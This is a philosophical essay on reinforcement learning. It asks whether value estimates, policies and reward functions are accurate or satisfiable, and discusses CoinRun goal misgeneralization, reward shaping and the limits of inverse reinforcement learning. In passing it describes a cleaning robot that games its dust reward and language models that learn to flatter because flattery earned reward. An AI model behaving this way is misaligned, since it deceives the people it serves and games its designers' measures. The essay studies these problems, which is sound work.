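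So the estimate has an accuracy condition, which is that the expected discounted reward from A is 0.5. That reward is actually 0.9, so the agent's estimate is off by 0.4, just as the thermostat's reading can be off by some number of degrees. But the estimate has no satisfaction condition. It is neither satisfied when the agent collects the reward at B nor frustrated if the agent stays stuck at A forever.

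The error signal equals the mistake here only because the agent was right about B. The table shows an agent that starts with both estimates at 0 and corrects each by half the prediction error.

| Run | Prediction error on leaving A | New estimate for A | Prediction error on leaving B | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
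| 4 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |

On the first run, the error signal at A is 0 even though the estimate is 0.9 too low, because the agent compares one wrong estimate with another and the two match. The estimate for A starts to rise only after the estimate for B has risen. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes this as passing credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it.

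An accurate estimate can also produce a prediction error. Suppose that leaving B gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. B's value is still 1, so an agent that estimates it at 1 is right. Yet each time the agent leaves B, its prediction error is either 9 or −1. These errors average out to zero only over many runs (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0).

The error signal may have an accuracy condition of its own. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that such signals are representations about other representations. On this view, the 0 on the first run was badly wrong if it represented how far the estimate for A was from the true value, but right if it represented only how two estimates compared. On a more modest view, the signal is just an internal evaluation that adjusts the system without representing anything.

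### What the number is an estimate of

The agent's estimate of 0.5 for V(A) was wrong only because the discount factor γ was 0.9. If γ were 0.5, V(A) would be 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the estimate would be correct.

Whether a value estimate is accurate also depends on the policy. Suppose A also has a side door that leads straight out and gives a reward of 0.6. An agent that still explores a little might go on to B 80% of the time and take the side door otherwise. Under this policy the value of A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, while under the best policy it is 0.9. An estimate of 0.84 is accurate for the average reward the agent will get under its current policy, but too low for what it could get under the best one.

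The designers' choice of learning method determines which of these the agent estimates. Butlin explains one such method, Q-learning, through DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. DQN estimates the value of each action in each state, Q(*s*, *a*), and its prediction error is R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*), where R is the reward and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in the new state. Because the formula always uses the next action with the highest estimate, the estimates concern the best policy even while the system explores. Someone who found the number 0.84 inside a network could not tell whether it was correct without knowing anything about how its designers had trained it.

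In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) describe value estimates as standing in for the total reward an agent can expect, so an estimate can be too high or too low. They seem to deny this when they write that success in reinforcement learning depends on reward and not on "veridicality", but they are objecting to the idea that all representations resemble the frog's "fly detectors", cells that respond to small dark dots moving across its visual field. Future reward isn't there to be detected in that way. They add that the expected reward depends on the agent. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat, so the same estimate for the same lump of sugar could be right in the monkey and wrong in the cat.

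### The same choices without any estimate

An agent can learn to go from A to B without storing value estimates. Some methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when reward has followed it. The resulting policy might be a list of rules such as "at A, go to B" and "at B, leave". This agent behaves exactly like one that has accurate value estimates and picks the best action, but it has no estimate for A that could be 0.4 too low.

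The list can still be bad if it sends the agent through the side door for 0.6, but its fault is then poor performance rather than inaccuracy, just as a blunt knife is a bad knife without being mistaken about anything. The same holds for policies that use probabilities. A probability of 0.8 for going on to B means that the agent goes there four times in five, not that the policy is 80% confident of something.

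An agent's choices are also a poor guide to how accurate its estimates are. The true values are 0.9 for going on to B and 0.6 for the side door. An agent that estimates them at 9 and 6 is wrong by a factor of ten about both but still makes the right choice. An agent that estimates them at 0.5 and 0.6 is much closer to the true values but wrongly chooses the side door.

Whether the list has a satisfaction condition depends on whether "go on to B" represents the action or merely sets it off, as Ward's triggers do. The definition of a policy does not settle this, since it requires only a mapping from situations to actions.

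### Reward without end

In the chain, the fact that the reward comes from leaving B does not establish that leaving B is the agent's goal. Consider an agent that earns 1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of its situation is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so an estimate of 8 would be inaccurate. Yet there is no state in which this agent has achieved its goal. After a thousand steps, the value is still 10 and the agent is no nearer to being finished.

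Training pushes the agent towards getting as much reward as possible. If that is also the agent's goal, then the goal is at least a proposition, and earning 1 at every step satisfies it. But an agent can hold an estimate of 10 and act on it without representing anything about the most reward possible. This description of the goal also needs adjusting when rewards are random. If B gives a reward of 10 one time in ten, an agent can choose perfectly and still receive nothing.

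The chain is more like the endless case than it looks. If B had a second exit with a reward of 2, leaving by the old one would become the worse choice, even though its reward would still be 1. As with Millie's ranking of drinks, the numbers order the possibilities but don't set a point at which the agent has got what it wanted.

### Why an estimate that drives choice resembles a belief

By the test of direction of fit, value estimates look more like beliefs than desires, though people often call them an agent's desires or preferences because they determine what many agents do. When an agent estimates the value of A at 0.5 and the discounted reward comes to 0.9, learning raises the estimate, and the agent does not try to lower the reward to 0.5.

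An estimate affects what the agent does through a rule that selects the action with the highest estimate. Suppose two agents at A have the same accurate estimates, 0.9 for going on to B and 0.6 for the side door. One selects the action with the highest estimate and goes on to B, while the other selects the lowest and takes the side door. Since both have the same estimates, the estimates alone can't be what makes one of them seek reward. Similarly, Jay's belief that Sally will be at the party keeps him at home only because he wants to avoid her.

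The comparison with Jay is imperfect, because he could also use his belief for other things, such as telling a friend who would like to meet Sally. A simple agent uses the estimate only in choosing actions and in learning. It would be reasonable to say that a state with such a narrow use is partly an instruction. Butlin mentions a related dispute among philosophers in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, slides for a talk on whether AI systems could have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Some philosophers think a pleasant experience amounts to "this is good", which could be inaccurate, while others think it amounts to "more of this!", which could only be obeyed or disobeyed.

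Butlin sets that dispute aside and looks at what each state does in the system. He regards DQN's action values as more like feelings of motivation than the evaluations in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. DQN's action values come at the end of the process of evaluating actions, whereas AlphaGo has a network that evaluates possible future positions, and these evaluations affect how the program evaluates moves. DQN's action values still have accuracy conditions, because training corrects them against reward.

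In some systems, the value estimate stops influencing the agent's behaviour once training ends. Actor–critic methods train a policy, the actor, with the help of a value estimate, the critic. If the finished policy runs without using the critic, engineers can delete the critic without changing the agent's behaviour. While the critic still exists, its estimates can be accurate or inaccurate, but they are no longer value-like dispositions.

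### The reward function as a standard

A value estimate can be wrong because the rewards determine what the estimate should have been. It is much harder to say what would make a reward function wrong. Rusanen and colleagues point out that two agents in the same world may have different reward functions without either function being more "veridical" than the other. They add that reward can't be evaluated in terms of satisfaction conditions either.

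Sripada makes a similar point in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* by comparing reinforcement learning with Bayesian learning. Value estimates correspond to a Bayesian learner's degrees of belief, because learning revises both. The reward function corresponds to accuracy, the standard by which those beliefs count as better or worse, and learning doesn't revise the standard. Sripada thinks people are likely to pair the reward function with the learner's initial beliefs instead. Those beliefs cease to matter given enough evidence, provided that the learner didn't begin by treating anything as certain or impossible, so the mistaken pairing suggests that agents with different reward functions would also converge on the right aims given enough experience. In Sripada's view, an agent with a higher reward for cheese than for grapes may end up with grapes through accident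 or ignorance, but can't choose them knowingly and competently.

Designers who want a clean room might reward a robot for each gram of dust it collects, then find that it tips the dust out and collects it again. They were mistaken about what behavior their rule would produce, but the rule itself wasn't inaccurate. A reward signal can be inaccurate, however, if it differs from what the rule gives, as when a faulty sensor causes a reward of 1 where the rule gives 0.

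A designer can also write a satisfaction condition into the reward rule, for instance by giving a reward of 1 if the key is in the chest and 0 if it isn't. The agent receives only the number. It might learn to represent the key being in the chest, or it might learn something else that led to the same rewards during training.

### Desire as treating something as a reward

Animals have no designer to give them rewards, so in them reward has to come from the brain. Timothy Schroeder, later with Nomy Arpaly, built a theory of desire on this. As Haas reports it, to desire that P for its own sake is to use one's capacity to represent that P "to constitute P as a reward". To be averse to P is to use that capacity to constitute P as a punishment. If someone wants her father to be happy, her reward system treats his being happy as a reward, and the stronger the reward signal, the stronger the desire.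 The theory can explain desires about the past, which are hard to explain if desiring something is being disposed to bring it about.

On this theory, every such desire has a proposition as its content and so has a satisfaction condition. The agent in the chain would desire that it leave B if it represented leaving B and treated what it represented as a reward. In most artificial training, these two requirements are not both met, or at least nothing guarantees that they are. The designers' program, which is outside the agent, makes leaving B a reward by checking the state and sending the reward, whether or not the agent represents anything.

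Graded rewards cause a further difficulty, because the theory requires a proposition in place of P and a graded reward doesn't single one out. A robot arm might receive more reward the closer its gripper comes to a cup, with 1 for touching it and 0.7 for a near miss. We could say that the arm desires that the gripper touch the cup, that it desires that the gripper be close to the cup, or that it has a separate desire, with its own strength, for every distance.

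Haas objects that the theory covers only what an agent wants for its own sake, as Schroeder acknowledged, and so leaves out wanting something as a means, such as wanting to grind the beans. She proposes instead that for an organism to desire that P is for it to attribute either reward or expected value to P, by a process that need not be conscious or deliberate. The agent in the chain could then desire to be at A, which has value but gives no reward.

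If that is right, a desire can have both satisfaction conditions, which its proposition determines, and accuracy conditions, which apply to its strength. Suppose the agent values A at 0.5 when A is worth 0.9. Being at A satisfies its desire to be there, but the strength of that desire is inaccurate.

Reward and value may not always attach to propositions. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, says that minds attribute them to objects, states, actions and policies, and to feelings and moods. Most of these are not true or false. She also suggests that philosophers may eventually do better to replace the notion of desire with reward and expected value. They would then stop asking what satisfies a desire, without having answered the question.

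### Desire as a perception of value

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie have defended a different view, that desire is something like perception. To want *p* to be true is for it to seem to you that *p* would be good, much as a stick half under water seems bent. Such an appearance can be false, and can persist even in someone who knows it is false. Desires then have accuracy conditions as well as satisfaction conditions, and a desire can meet one without meeting the other. If peace would be good, a desire for peace in the middle of a war is accurate but unsatisfied. If there is nothing good about a smoker having a cigarette, his desire for one is inaccurate, even if he satisfies it.

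Value estimates are like appearances of this sort in that they are fallible, come in degrees and guide choice, but they estimate reward, and what earns reward need not be good. An agent that earns 1 for smashing a vase, and values smashing it at 1, has made no mistake. On a perceptual theory, the agent might be under an illusion about what is good, but the standard definitions include no goodness apart from reward for it to be wrong about.

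In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) notes that in standard reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to maximise. He thinks that in natural agents these roles are separate. On his account, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to obtain and whose estimates of it can be wrong. He compares this to depth perception, in which an object produces a pattern on the retina, which leads to a representation of the object's distance, not of the retina. Similarly, food causes a reward signal, which updates a representation of basic value, not of the signal.

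This explains why a person who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, although they have received no new reward. It also explains why someone who produced the reward signal directly, by pressing a button, could discount it once they knew its source. The signal would be misleading evidence, and people discount optical illusions in the same way.

De Font-Reaulx argues against two other views of reward. The first identifies reward with innate signals from things such as food, sex and injury. He objects that science and love would then be mere means to those signals, and that the best life would consist of pressing the button. The second identifies reward with the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem, which would build satisfaction conditions into reward from the start. He objects that people presumably acquire such goals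 by learning, and that learning already requires a target.

Basic value needn't be a real property of the world. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and thinks Kurt's psychology would make sense even if nothing were holy. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes value representations accurate. Oddie, by contrast, holds that value is real.

In the formal version of the proposal, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step. If the reward signal is right on average about that value, temporal-difference learning still converges on the correct estimates, at least in the simple case where the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state. The learning doesn't converge on the correct estimates if the signal is systematically misleading, as in de Font-Reaulx's example, where θ favours healthy eating but the signal favours sugar.

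That example also exposes a weakness. An agent that learns only from the signal will become skilled and persistent at seeking sugar, and it is hard to see what would make healthy eating its goal all along. People who put down the doughnut override the signal, which is some evidence that they have another target. The agent in the chain can't do this. Such an agent both learns from reward and aims at it, which de Font-Reaulx treats as a special case of his own model.

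### Agents that plan

The agents described so far are model-free. They store values or a policy, but nothing about which state leads to which. A model-based agent also learns to predict the next state and reward for each action, and uses these predictions to look ahead. Haas compares such an agent to a chess player who works through several upcoming moves and picks the branch with the highest total expected value.

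Suppose the reward for leaving B drops to 0, and both agents learn this at B. The model-free agent lowers its estimate for B but keeps 0.9 for A until it passes through A again. The planner has stored that A leads to B, so it can immediately calculate that A is now worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. Some tests that distinguish habit from goal pursuit depend on this difference.

A model adds states that can be accurate or inaccurate. It may wrongly predict that A leads to B, or wrongly predict the reward at B, and either error will make the planner's estimate for A inaccurate. But its predictions need not be about anything a person would recognise. Rusanen and colleagues discuss a planning system built by Julian Schrittwieser and his co-workers, whose internal states had to support predictions of reward, value and policy but did not have to match the true state of the environment. Such a system could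 plan well in a maze without having any internal state that represents that the key is in the chest.

Planning also makes satisfaction conditions more plausible. A planner that settles on the route through B represents an outcome that hasn't happened yet and acts to bring it about. If the door jams, the plan has failed, and the remedy is to do something about the door, as it would be with a goal. The plan therefore has a satisfaction condition that a value estimate alone lacks. The outcome may still be only a means to reward, though, and the values used to choose the route don't specify how much would be enough.

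Philosophers disagree about how much depends on this. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward with a model are capable of what may reasonably be called action for reasons. His earlier article explains why the model-free ones count. Reinforcement learning selects outputs for what they make possible later, as when the agent learns to leave A because B gives reward. An image classifier learns the right label for each picture separately, and its labels don't affect which picture comes next. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, identifying the essential property of agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. By that standard, the agent that follows a list would not be an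 agent. Both positions are compatible with the same account of how the list-follower works, so choosing between them doesn't settle what its states represent.

### Scoring thoughts instead of outcomes

Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI modelled on the brain, points out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a planner can't check an imagined future against the real reward function. The agent learns about that function only by seeing it in action, so when it considers something it has never done, it has to select a plan using a learned prediction of reward, which is another estimate.

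Byrnes also proposes that in a brain-like AI, learned "thought assessors" would score thoughts rather than outcomes. A thought, in his sense, is whatever combination of concepts is active, which may concern an action, a result, a plan or a mixture of these. "I'm going to the store, and then I'll have milk" might score well because of the walk or the milk. Going to the gym may be more appealing when thought of as "going to the gym to get fit", although the movements would be the same. The same future can become more or less attractive depending on which of its aspects come to mind, and Byrnes thinks this can lead to circular preferences.

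Jeffrey's formula would then not fit the agent, because it gives a proposition a single desirability, fixed by the worlds in which it is true, however the agent thinks of it. A defender of propositions could answer that they are built out of concepts, so two ways of thinking about one future involve two propositions. That answer helps with the gym example. It helps less with Byrnes's example of liking football, because football is a concept that isn't true or false.

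The scores would have accuracy conditions, because in Byrnes's account the assessors learn to predict signals that a built-in part of the system supplies, such as those for pain or a sweet taste. The scores would not separate what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. For example, Byrnes used to take out his phone to check Twitter. After enough repetitions he began to take it out without knowing why, because the thought that is active when a reward arrives gets the credit for it. This account concerns a type of AI that nobody has built, and it rests on Byrnes's reading of neuroscience.

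### What carries over to language models

Many language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Often it comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. In a common version, if one answer scores *d* points more than another, the reward model's predicted probability that people will prefer it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A 1-point lead gives a probability of about 0.73, which is inaccurate if people prefer that answer only half the time.

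So the same network is an estimator in its own training and a reward function in the language model's training. If it overrates flattery, its estimates of what people prefer are inaccurate. But if a language model learns to flatter, its behavior reflects no corresponding error about its reward, because flattery earned that reward.

When people use the finished language model, the reward model and the critic, if there was one, are normally absent. The policy remains, and it maps the text so far to probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. A policy can fit this definition without containing an estimate of value.

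Training might have produced evaluative representations anyway. Butlin observes that in ordinary model-free training the reward arrives after the network has processed its input, so it changes the weights but doesn't affect the processing that led to it. He accepts that a network can still evaluate things when it isn't receiving rewards. AlphaGo's value network, for example, evaluates positions in games where there is no reward signal and no learning. In a method called algorithm distillation, a network can link rewards to earlier observations and actions, which then affects what it does next. Butlin also mentions evidence that language models have evaluative representations that affect which tasks they choose. He thinks these come more from modelling a persona than from reinforcement learning. If so, the reward model's scores would be the wrong standard for judging their accuracy.

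Language agents, by contrast, combine a language model with files that store memories and plans. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses some in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the residents and asked what activities they would like. According to the paper, the best candidate for such an agent's desire that P is a sentence in its memory of the form "You desire that P".

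The proposition for this desire is stored as a plain English sentence, and the desire is satisfied if the party takes place, though there is the usual question of what sort of party would count. Reward in training did not influence the choice of proposition. If someone replaced the sentence with one about a chess tournament, the same language model would presumably start planning a tournament.

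## What could fix the content of an agent's goal

The Smallville agent's goal was an English sentence in a file, and English speakers had already settled what its words meant. A trained network usually contains no such sentence. If some state inside a network does steer it towards something, some fact about the agent, its surroundings or its history must make that state a goal that *p* rather than a goal that *q*. Philosophers have looked for this fact in what the state correlates with, what it brings about, why training produced it, and which interpretation makes most sense of the agent's behaviour. Their theories don't always agree, and the disagreements are easiest to see in a video game.

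### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin lay in a random place.

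The agents still made their way past the obstacles to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent remains capable in a new setting but seems to pursue something other than what earned it reward. An agent with no interest in coins would still hit some by chance, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Their agents missed the coin less often than that baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a similarly small difference. Its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent was merely better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck, since it ran right past the coin.

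Agents went for the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and his co-workers replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to pursue coins anywhere. The 2023 paper describes an agent that learned to pursue coins anywhere after extra experience in the test levels, where it received no reward.

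Langosco and colleagues also studied the two parts of their agents separately: an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated value. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent right, through the wall and past it, all 114 times the agent got there. So the actor's goal seemed to be moving right, while the critic seemed to assign high value to being at the wall.

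### What the state correlates with

Perhaps a state in a network represents whatever it carries information about, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's exact version of this idea. A state carries the information that *p* if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of *p* given the state is 1. It represents that *p* if it carried this information while the agent was learning to use it. If the state later occurs when *p* is false, it misrepresents, because what it represents was fixed during learning.

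Other philosophers ask for less than certainty. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires only that the state and the feature share some information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X), the entropy of X, measures how uncertain the value of X is on average, and H(X | Y) measures how uncertain it remains for someone who knows Y. If knowing Y doesn't reduce this uncertainty, the difference H(X) − H(X | Y) is zero.

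Neither version can separate the coin from the wall in training. In each training level, the position of one determined the position of the other, so any pattern of activations carried exactly as much information about the coin's position as about the wall's. If the learning period determines content, the state represents both or neither. Correlations in the test levels can distinguish the two, and there the critic's output follows the wall.

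Goals raise a further problem because a goal is typically active while its proposition is false. A CoinRun agent runs right for the whole level and touches the coin, if at all, only on the last step. Whatever state drives the running therefore correlates strongly with *not* touching the coin. If this correlation fixed the goal's content, the agent's goal would be not to touch the coin.

Information may still help indirectly by settling which of the agent's states are about coins and which are about walls. Yetman limits the account to representations that are supposed to match the world, and also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature the information is about, and that the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody's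 route through the city depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink. A CoinRun agent might similarly carry information about the coin's position that has no effect on where the agent runs.

### What the state brings about

Theories of use start from a state's effects instead of its causes. The best known is the belief-desire-action principle. In Chalmers's rough formulation, an agent desires *p* if its actions would make *p* true, provided it is right about the world. This principle suits goals much better than correlation does, because it doesn't require *p* to be true yet.

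When the coin is halfway along the level, running right takes the agent past the coin to the end. If the agent's beliefs about the level are true, its goal has something to do with the end, or with moving right. But suppose it believes that the coin is at the far end, as it always used to be, and doesn't recognise the object it is passing. If that belief were true, running right would get it the coin. So its behaviour fits either a desire for the coin combined with a false belief, or a desire to move right combined with true beliefs. The first explanation is plausible, and Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that might not recognise the coin in an unfamiliar place.

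We could try to fix the content of the agent's beliefs first. Success semantics, an approach that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, defines the truth condition of a belief as whatever would guarantee the success of the actions it leads to. But an action succeeds when it satisfies the agent's desire, so we need the content of the desire to find the content of the beliefs. This is circular, because the belief-desire-action principle uses the content of the beliefs to find the content of the desire. We can look for an assignment of contents that satisfies both principles at once, but two different assignments already do so for the CoinRun agent.

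Yetman objects to tying representation to success at all. Someone who holds a map the wrong way round will fail as reliably as someone who holds it correctly will succeed, and it seems wrong to deny that the first person has a map. This objection is about beliefs, but it bears on goals too, since an agent could represent the coin correctly and use the representation in a way that never gets it to the coin.

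Running right also has many effects that nobody would call goals, such as leaving enemies behind and changing what is on the screen. We can test whether the agent is after a particular effect by preventing that effect and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. The permeable wall is close to such a test. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back, and this one did neither.

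### What training selected the state for

Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, explain a state's content by its function. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. On these theories, the content of a goal state is likewise the effect that explains why evolution or learning kept that state. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models is a selection process of the kind these theories require, and the training of CoinRun agents seems to be one as well.

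Here the agent's goal can be identified as touching the coin rather than reaching the wall. The two always coincided in training, but the agent earned points for touching the coin. If the coin had been elsewhere, running to the end would have earned nothing, and training wouldn't have strengthened that behaviour. An agent that runs past a coin has therefore failed to achieve its own goal, much as a frog fails when it snaps at a pellet.

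But training reinforced a chain of effects. Moving right led to the end, reaching the end led to the coin, and touching the coin led to points. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people, who evolved under selection for having descendants but tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. If an intermediate effect can be the content of a human desire, then moving right can be the content of the agent's goal.

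A variation on the experiment makes the difficulty worse. Imagine a second team whose program gives 10 points for reaching the end wall and ignores the coin. If the coin is always at the wall, and the agent touches both at the same moment, the two programs give the same rewards at every step. If both teams also start from the same random numbers, they end up with identical networks. A version of teleosemantics that assigns goals by what the program checked for would give one network the goal of getting the coin and the other the goal of being at the wall, although they would act identically in every level anyone could build. Assigning goals this way can't help us predict what either agent will do, though it may be a reasonable way to say what each is *supposed* to do.

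The agents that saw a few randomly placed coins in training raise a related problem. Their training also rewarded only the coin, so the theory assigns them the same goal as the agents that ran past it. This implies that the two groups differ in skill, even though the agents that ran past the coin were skilled at getting through the level.

### The interpretation that makes most sense

Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett explain content through interpretation. An agent's beliefs and desires are, roughly, the ones we would have to attribute to it to make the best sense of it, assuming it is mostly rational. They differ over what evidence an interpreter can use. Davidson allows only behaviour, while Lewis allows all the physical facts about the agent, including those about its brain. Dennett also relies mainly on behaviour. For instance, we might say that a bear hibernates as if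 it believes that cold weather makes food scarce, which helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes.

Langosco and colleagues use a formula that turns this idea into a calculation:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the probability, before we observe the agent, that it is pursuing the reward function R. P(behaviour | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave as this one did. In the training levels, an agent pursuing the coin would behave the same way as one pursuing the end of the level. If we initially thought the coin was three times as probable as the end, we would still think so after 100,000 levels.

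This changes in the levels where the coin has been moved. An interpreter who says that the agent wants the coin must also say that it is strangely blind to coins, so it makes more sense to say that the agent wants to move right. This verdict still depends on the starting plausibilities, P(R), and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful ones are generally hard to define.

Lewis's interpreter would have more evidence, but the evidence would conflict. The critic's estimates suggest that the wall is what matters, while the actor runs through it. If both are parts of the agent, no simple goal makes sense of everything in it. We could leave the critic out, since the finished policy doesn't use it, but we would have to decide what counts as the agent before we start interpreting it.

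| What determines the content | Goal of the agent that always found the coin at the end | Where there is no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation during training | Something to do with the coin or the wall | Between the coin and the wall |
| Effects, if beliefs are true | Moving right, or the coin if it is mistaken about where the coin is | Until something else settles its beliefs |
| Selection | Touching the coin | Whether intermediate effects count |
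| Best interpretation | Moving right | On the training levels alone, or if the critic is part of the agent |

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Moving the coin helped because an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to move right would then do different things. Some descriptions of what an agent is after can't be separated even in this way, so long as the agent plans and discounts as before. The simplest examples come from potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define as follows. Give every state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, with 0 for states that end the episode. Then change the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′:

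new reward = old reward + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Andrew Ng and his co-workers proved in 1999 that this change never affects which policies are best.

Suppose the earlier chain of A and B, including the side door, has a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a potential of 1 for A and 2 for B.

| Step | Old reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B to the exit | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
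| A to the exit by the side door | 0.6 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.4 |

Under the old rewards, going through B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the side door is worth 0.6. Under the new ones, they are worth 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.1 and −0.4. Going through B is better by 0.3 either way, because the potential of B raises the reward for arriving there and lowers the reward for leaving by amounts that cancel after discounting. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every route.

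Yet the two sets of rewards suggest very different goals. With the old rewards, the agent seems to want to leave B, while with the new ones it seems to like arriving at B and dislike leaving. It would still leave even if it could wait there forever, because each step of waiting would have a new reward of 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, for a discounted total of −2, whereas leaving has a reward of −1. If desiring something is treating it as a reward, as Schroeder holds, agents with these two reward functions have different desires even though they behave identically.

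One response is that the two functions express the same preferences, as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperature. That works while the discount factor stays at 0.9, but if it drops to 0.5, the functions favor different actions. Under the old rewards, going through B is then worth 0.5, so the agent should take the side door for 0.6. Under the new rewards, going through B is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the side door is still worth −0.4, so the agent should go through B.

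### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out a reward function from an agent's behaviour, but many reward functions can fit the same policy. Ng and Russell acknowledged this when they formally introduced the problem in 2000, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). In the extreme case, a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

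Langosco and colleagues report that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two sources of this ambiguity in 2016. Representational ambiguity arises because some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, don't change how policies rank. Experimental ambiguity arises when the agent hasn't yet been in a situation where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. The CoinRun agent's training levels left experimental ambiguity, which new levels can reduce.

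How much an observer can recover also depends on how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate compare agents that always choose optimally with agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In Boltzmann rationality, a common model of noisy choice, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where β determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. If β is 1, the agent at A goes through B with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 57% of the time, under both the old and the new rewards. An observer who knows β can work out that the two routes differ in value by 0.3. An optimal agent would go through B every time, whether the reward for the side door was 0.6 or 0.1.

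Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy agent's behaviour determines its reward function up to potential shaping and changes that leave every action's expected reward the same, such as giving a reward of 10 one time in ten instead of 1 every time. An observer can therefore rank every possible policy correctly in the environment where they watched the agent. Except in special cases, optimal behaviour shows only which policies are best, not how the others compare.

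These guarantees don't extend to new environments. The change of discount factor in the chain is one example, and Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. If the discount factor or the effects of actions differ at all from those in the original environment, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows. For the discount factor, their proof assumes only that actions affect what happens next. This is a worst case, and most candidates may be much closer together. Candidates can differ partly because training doesn't cover every situation. In CoinRun, for example, the agent never touched a coin halfway along a level during training, so a reward function that gives 10 points for doing so fits the training behaviour as well as one that gives 0 or −10.

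All this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered an observer who has to learn this from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility results in 2018, showing that some of the solutions will be useless even if the observer prefers simple explanations. For instance, an agent that maximises a reward function behaves exactly like one that minimises its negative, so the observer can't tell them apart by their behaviour.

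### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients healthy as possible. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and the AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how that rate varies with blood pressure. It must now treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level.

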